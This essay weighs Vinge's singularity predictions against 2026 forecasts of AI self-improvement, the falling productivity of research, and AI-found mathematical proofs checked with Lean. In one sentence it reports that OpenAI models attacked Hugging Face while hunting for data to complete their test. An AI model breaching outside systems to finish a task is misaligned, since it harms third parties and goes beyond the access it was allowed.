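The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Clark now thinks it more likely that AI could fully improve itself by then. At the slower end, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026.

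| Forecaster | Event | Date | Years after the column |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | 2027 | 44 |
| Clark | Full self-improvement becomes possible | 2027 | 44 |
| Hassabis | AGI | About 2030 | 47 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) | 57 |

These forecasts are for different events, so they don't directly disagree. None of the events is quite the one Vinge described, although a world in which machines do all the work, including research, must be close to it. The first three dates fall inside the window of 2005 to 2030 that he gave in 1993, and Erdil's is ten years after it. All four fall well before 2083, the limit that the column's remark about nuclear war implies.

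Much depends on whether AI speeds up AI research by doing research itself. TasteVal, a test that Clark describes, gives a model a fixed research problem in AI development and measures how well it designs experiments and draws conclusions from them. The best model beat a baseline from 24 experts at about a thirtieth of the cost. The test doesn't cover choosing the problem, which may be harder. Hassabis told Axios in May that he saw only "soft self-improvement", with AI making human engineers more productive.

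The main reason for doubt is that discoveries get harder to make. *Summary*, an outline of philosophical objections to the singularity hypothesis, cites a leading estimate that research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept up its pace only by spending far more on research. Clark accepts that ideas have been getting harder to find, but he expects a much larger number of researchers to overcome this. He imagines a billion virtual scientists, compared with about ten million human ones today.

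Suppose that this hundredfold increase made progress a hundred times faster at first, and that each further 43 years' worth of progress again made research eighteen times less productive. The first 43 years' worth would then take about two and a half years. The next 43 years' worth would take about 46 years, because the growing difficulty of research would by then have cancelled most of the hundredfold increase. Progress would be very fast at first and then return to roughly the old pace. For an explosion of the kind Good described, the number or the ability of the researchers has to keep rising fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty. With AI both might, so the estimate for chips doesn't settle whether one will happen.

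The column's comparison with evolution, as later accounts describe it, has held up fairly well. Engineers finished the first general-purpose electronic computer, ENIAC, in 1945. If machines match people in general ability between 2027 and 2040, engineers will have taken 82 to 95 years, which is more than 20,000 times faster than evolution. They had a large advantage, however, because today's systems learn from text that people wrote, while human intelligence evolved without an example to copy.

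Vinge wrote "we will", and in the quoted lines only a nuclear war could delay the event. People in 2026 discuss a less drastic way to delay it, which is to slow AI development deliberately. The AI Futures Project's forecast is conditional on nobody doing this much. According to Kurtenbach, Anthropic proposed in September that the leading companies work out a coordinated way to pause. Altman said in December that he wasn't very confident that full self-improvement would go well for people. The competition that Vinge described in 1993 may stop the companies from slowing down. If they managed it, though, a writer could imagine an intelligible future without a nuclear war.

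### Whether people can follow the new proofs

Mathematics is a good place to test the claim about understanding, because AI has surpassed people by more there than almost anywhere else. It is also an unusually favorable case, because software can check proofs, while no comparable software exists for economic policy. *Some Notes on AI*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, points out that AI agents are better at being convincing than at being right, but that mathematicians can combine them with proof-checking software.

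The best-known checker is Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of an argument. The start-up Physical Superintelligence used it on Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis's conjecture about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones, which had been open since 2008. Clark reports that the company's system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day and that Lean accepted it. People therefore knew that the conjecture was true before they had to understand why, though they still had to check that the statement in Lean was the one Aaronson and Ambainis meant.

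This gap between knowing and understanding is older than the column. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer work through nearly 2,000 cases, which no person could reasonably check by hand. Some mathematicians disliked the proof, but mathematics didn't become unintelligible. An AI result can also be easy to verify without it being clear how anyone would have thought of it. For example, to check a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, one of the two conjectures settled before Musk's post, it is enough to calculate one determinant and find two inputs that give the same output.

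So far, specialists have been able to do more than check AI's mathematical results. In "The Mathocalypse", a post of October 2026, Aaronson reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said its proof introduces a completely new construction. To say that, she had to understand the proof well enough to compare it with earlier attempts. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), the computer scientist Henry Yuen responds to an earlier batch of OpenAI's results. He had "a complicated mix of feelings" about one that settled a question he had spent a couple of years on as a student, but called another, a new kind of infinite group, "simple, easy-to-describe".

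People have also built on AI's ideas. After an OpenAI model refuted the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a group of mathematicians constructed a counterexample to a different conjecture. Aaronson, in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, says that the mathematicians did almost all of the work but were directly inspired by the model's refutation. They are much more like students of a brilliant but rather uncommunicative teacher than like goldfish, which have never improved on a human idea.

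This is evidence against the strong claim as applied to the AI of 2026. It is weaker evidence about later systems, which may produce proofs that no specialist can understand. The evidence is also biased, because mathematicians write enthusiastically about the proofs they could follow and may not write about the rest.

The mild claim looks better. In his lecture, Clark said that people were already spending time trying to decode what AI had discovered, and he asked how much of it they need to understand. He expects AI to invent scientific instruments suited to its own ways of working. The volume of results adds to the difficulty. Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* goes through one batch of results that ranges from group theory to the complexity of quantum games. Few people could understand even that list, and no one could master all the proofs as fast as they arrive.

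Outside mathematics, people's ability to predict events has declined more than their ability to understand them. OpenAI didn't anticipate the attack on Hugging Face, but could explain afterwards that the models had been looking for data to complete their test. Altman said in December that he couldn't confidently predict 2029, and Stripe wrote that the world was "becoming harder to predict". Both still made predictions. Altman expects an end to the common cold, and Clark offered the IMF a scenario in which American output reaches 44 trillion dollars by 2030, though people who took the column literally would not give such a figure.

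### The route turned out to matter

Of the four routes that Vinge listed in 1993, machines have advanced by far the most. Nobody has used biology to raise human intelligence above its natural range, and in 2025 Altman still listed high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces among the things that people might invent by 2035. People do now work with AI as a partner, which Vinge had thought the easier route, but AI has improved much faster than the people using it.

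The column's statement that the means "cannot yet be predicted" was a little too strong. Good had guessed in 1965 that the means would be a very large artificial neural network that learned partly from reward and punishment, which roughly describes today's leading systems. In Vinge's defence, few researchers worked on neural networks in 1983, and nobody could have known then that Good's guess was right.

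His other statement, that the means is "not important", has held up less well. Clark told the IMF that there is only one of him and it took almost forty years to make him, whereas a company with enough computers can create any number of AI systems at once. A million copies of a machine would not change the world at the same speed as one enhanced genius. And with machines ahead instead of enhanced people, even the engineers who build them are outsiders trying to follow. Altman doesn't think this has to last because, as he said in December, "I think people will get smarter".
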